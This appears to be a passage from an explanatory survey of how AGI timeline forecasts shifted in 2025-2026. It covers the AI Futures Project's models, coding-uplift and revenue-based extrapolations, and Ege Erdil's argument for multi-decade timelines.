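| AI at top-expert level, April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| AI at top-expert level, January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| AI at top-expert level, April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

During 2025, both forecasters pushed back their dates for expert-level AI. In 2026 they moved the dates earlier, but in April both still expected it later than they had a year before. Wiblin (2026) recalls that other people also pushed back their dates in the second half of 2025, after moving them earlier when OpenAI's first reasoning models came out.

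Very little of the project's shift to later dates came from watching people use AI. With Lifland's settings, the December model put superhuman coding, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, about five years later than the old model did. About two of those years came from weaker help from AI before that milestone. Slower growth in computing power and staff, the computing needed for experiments, and changes to other settings added about a year each. Lifland did cite use in July 2025, when he moved his median for expert-level AI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of "downlift", or evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down.

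### Why the project's dates moved earlier in 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates forward by about a year and a half, mostly because of METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI could do. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long this length takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered his threshold for an automated coder from completing three-year tasks 80 percent of the time to completing one-year tasks 80 percent of the time. With a doubling every four months, that change alone moves his date forward by about six months.

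Sales were supporting evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release, and Anthropic's total revenue was still growing tenfold a year. The project thought the growing use of coding agents might be an even bigger change than the test results, but it did not yet have a formula for turning sales into a date.

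A comment under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* shows how much the new dates depend on progress speeding up. The commenter calculated that if the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 125 days, the measured rate, AI would complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time in February 2029. Year-long tasks would take another 3.6 doublings, until spring 2030, nearly two years after Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder.

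Kokotajlo's date is earlier because he expects the doublings to get faster, even without AI's help in research. If AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, the length it can handle will have no limit, and steady doubling can't produce that in a finite time. This is a reasonable argument that the doublings must speed up at some point, but it doesn't show when. Another commenter pointed out that changing the setting for this effect could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

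Someone else replied that the later date fits recent history badly. If AI was doing at most 20 percent of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5 percent a year later, automation is rising quickly. An S-shaped curve through those two points reaches 99 percent in late 2031. The reply depends on both percentages, which are rough estimates.

### Productivity and sales as inputs

The next update from AI Futures Project made use part of the calculation. Its preferred measure is now coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. The forecasters subtract one from this number, so that no speed-up counts as zero, and assume that the rest doubles at a steady rate:

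months to an automated coder = doubling time in months × log2((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20x. They imply 4.2 doublings, which would take about 21 months. If the count starts in mid-2026, an automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

Most of the uncertainty comes from today's uplift. In April 2026, an internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4x, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. A METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x, for which the same formula gives 44 and 33 months, or early 2030 and spring 2029. METR thought its result was too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. The project acknowledges that the Anthropic staff's estimate is probably too high. Kokotajlo's 2x lies between the two and fits Thomas Kwa's later calculation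 that Anthropic's researchers had become more than twice as productive.

The doubling time also depends on these surveys. Uplift at Anthropic appeared to rise from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, doubling roughly every two months. The project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of the company's usual pace. But the 1.25x figure was the median for a selected group of heavy Claude Code users, while the 4x figure was a geometric mean from a later survey, so some of the rise may come from differences in who was surveyed and how their answers were averaged. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months allows for some of this, partly because he deferred to colleagues who thought the doubling time was longer.

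The project's revenue method assumes that the leading AI company's revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also relies on a guess at how much revenue would correspond to an automated coder. The index is currently rising by about 15 points a year, which implies tenfold annual revenue growth. The forecasters expected a slowdown, so they used five- to sevenfold growth instead. A company can also raise its revenue by using more of its chips to serve customers or by charging them more, without any improvement in its AI.

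All three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the agreement adds only a little evidence, because the methods share assumptions about how fast AI will improve and the same people chose the inputs. The project team said it might have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views, and Lifland had looked at the simple uplift results before choosing his own numbers.

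The update also compared events with *AI 2027* and found that progress was about 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. At 75 percent, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent, in early 2028. Partly because of this comparison, Kokotajlo set his date one month earlier than the model's. A third forecaster at the project thought the model was overconfident and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent.

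Overall, the project's dates became slightly earlier. A reader put Kokotajlo's new median for expert-level AI at less than two and a half years away, around the start of 2029. The forecasts now assume that developers move as fast as technically feasible and that no government slows them down, so the forecasts are less cautious than predictions of what will actually happen.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts still differ by several years, even though they use the same model and evidence. AI Futures Project says their disagreement about when an automated coder will arrive comes largely from intuition. Kokotajlo finds it natural that recent progress in coding agents leads to one in 2027 or 2028. When a reader observed that their dates were not getting closer together, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. They also disagree about how soon expert-level AI would follow an automated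 coder. In April, Kokotajlo expected a gap of about one year and Lifland about three.

### Erdil's case for long timelines

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, used sales to argue for a much later date. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he put full automation of remote work about 20 years away and gave it a 30 percent chance of happening within ten. He doesn't appear to have published a revised date in 2026.

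He first estimated how much remote work is worth. Workers receive about 60 percent of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46 percent of US wages, or $7.4 trillion a year. The United States is about a quarter of the world economy, and other countries have fewer such jobs, so he put the worldwide value at $20 trillion. He took that as the revenue that would go with full automation.

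Erdil then extrapolated the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia, which reflects AI spending by many companies. If it grew exponentially at a steady rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years. But since early 2023, Nvidia's annualised revenue had risen by about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take centuries. Erdil expected something between the two, with the growth rate falling by about 30 percent each time revenue doubled. He compared AI with internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s before growth slowed about tenfold.

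He said the exact slowdown didn't matter for his conclusion, because any realistic one would put full automation decades away, but a simple calculation suggests that it does. Suppose revenue starts at $100 billion and takes a year to double the first time. Reaching $20 trillion requires 7.6 doublings. If the growth rate falls by 10 percent with each doubling, this takes about 11 years. It takes about 18 years if the rate falls by 20 percent, and 34 if it falls by 30 percent.

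The forecast date also depends on which companies' revenue is extrapolated. In December 2025, the leading AI developers were together earning about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1x annually. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calculates that this trend would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. It would reach Erdil's $20 trillion about a year earlier. Growth was this fast partly because revenue started small, and the project gives the result only some weight.

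Sales could also mislead forecasters into setting very late dates. A reply to a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* said that trends pointed to annualised revenue of $100 billion for Anthropic and $60 billion for OpenAI by the end of 2026. By Davidson's rule, their combined revenue would correspond to about 0.3 percent of cognitive tasks. The Remote Labor Index suggests that AI has probably already passed 1 percent. Both estimates can be right if customers pay a small fraction of the wages that the work would otherwise cost.

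Erdil doubted that AI would stay so cheap. Computers are vastly better than brains at tasks such as arithmetic, which the brain didn't evolve to do, but their advantage is smaller for more human kinds of work. He estimated that AI was about 1,000 times as fast as people at translation but less than ten times as fast at multi-step research tasks. AI revenue per high-end chip had stayed at about $10,000 a year since ChatGPT came out, even though the models had improved greatly.

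For that reason, he expected full automation to need at least as much computing power as all human brains provide. At 1e15 operations a second per brain, that is about 8e24 operations a second. All of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could do 4e21, 2,000 times less. Erdil calculated that in 20 years, cheaper chips and $10 trillion of spending a year would provide more than enough. But if the world's AI computing power tripled every year from the end of 2024, it would match all human brains in late 2031. Like his revenue argument, his chip argument therefore gives a late date only if growth slows.

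It remains unclear whether AI can speed up its own development before it has transformed the rest of the economy. Erdil thought this unlikely because research involves much more than writing code, and because more AI researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips for experiments. He gave about a 10 percent chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times as fast for at least a few months without much growth in computing power. METR's 2026 findings at Anthropic are some evidence against him, since AI appears to have sped up progress there already. However, a doubling is far from a tenfold increase, and Anthropic was adding chips at the same time.

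### Small economic effects and messy work

Forecasts based on broader economic statistics give even later dates. Erdil noted that extrapolating the share of US income that goes to workers would put full automation a century or more away. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median date for US growth above 5 percent a year as 2055 to 2060. Both figures depend on adoption, so they are weak evidence about the 20 percent point.

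Some sceptics argue that AI's limitations explain why it is used so little. A podcast host who interviews AI researchers wrote in June 2025 that large companies hadn't transformed their work because it was hard to get ordinary human-like labour out of language models, not because their managers were too old-fashioned. He blamed this partly on the models' inability to keep learning on the job. If he was right, waiting for firms to adapt would not help much, and AI sales would grow only as the models improved.

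AI progress in 2026 has been fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30, after AI succeeded at very large software engineering (SWE) jobs of this kind. The post predicted that AI would complete half of such jobs by the end of 2026, even if they would take a person years. It still rated full research automation by 2028 as unlikely, which suggests that success at these jobs is only weak evidence about the rest of research.

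80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the difference between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting. It describes trials in which AI manages a real shop and a café, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The trials are small, but they test work that coding benchmarks leave out. If AI managers keep needing people to step in while coding agents improve, Kokotajlo could be right about an automated coder in 2028 and still be years too early about full automation.
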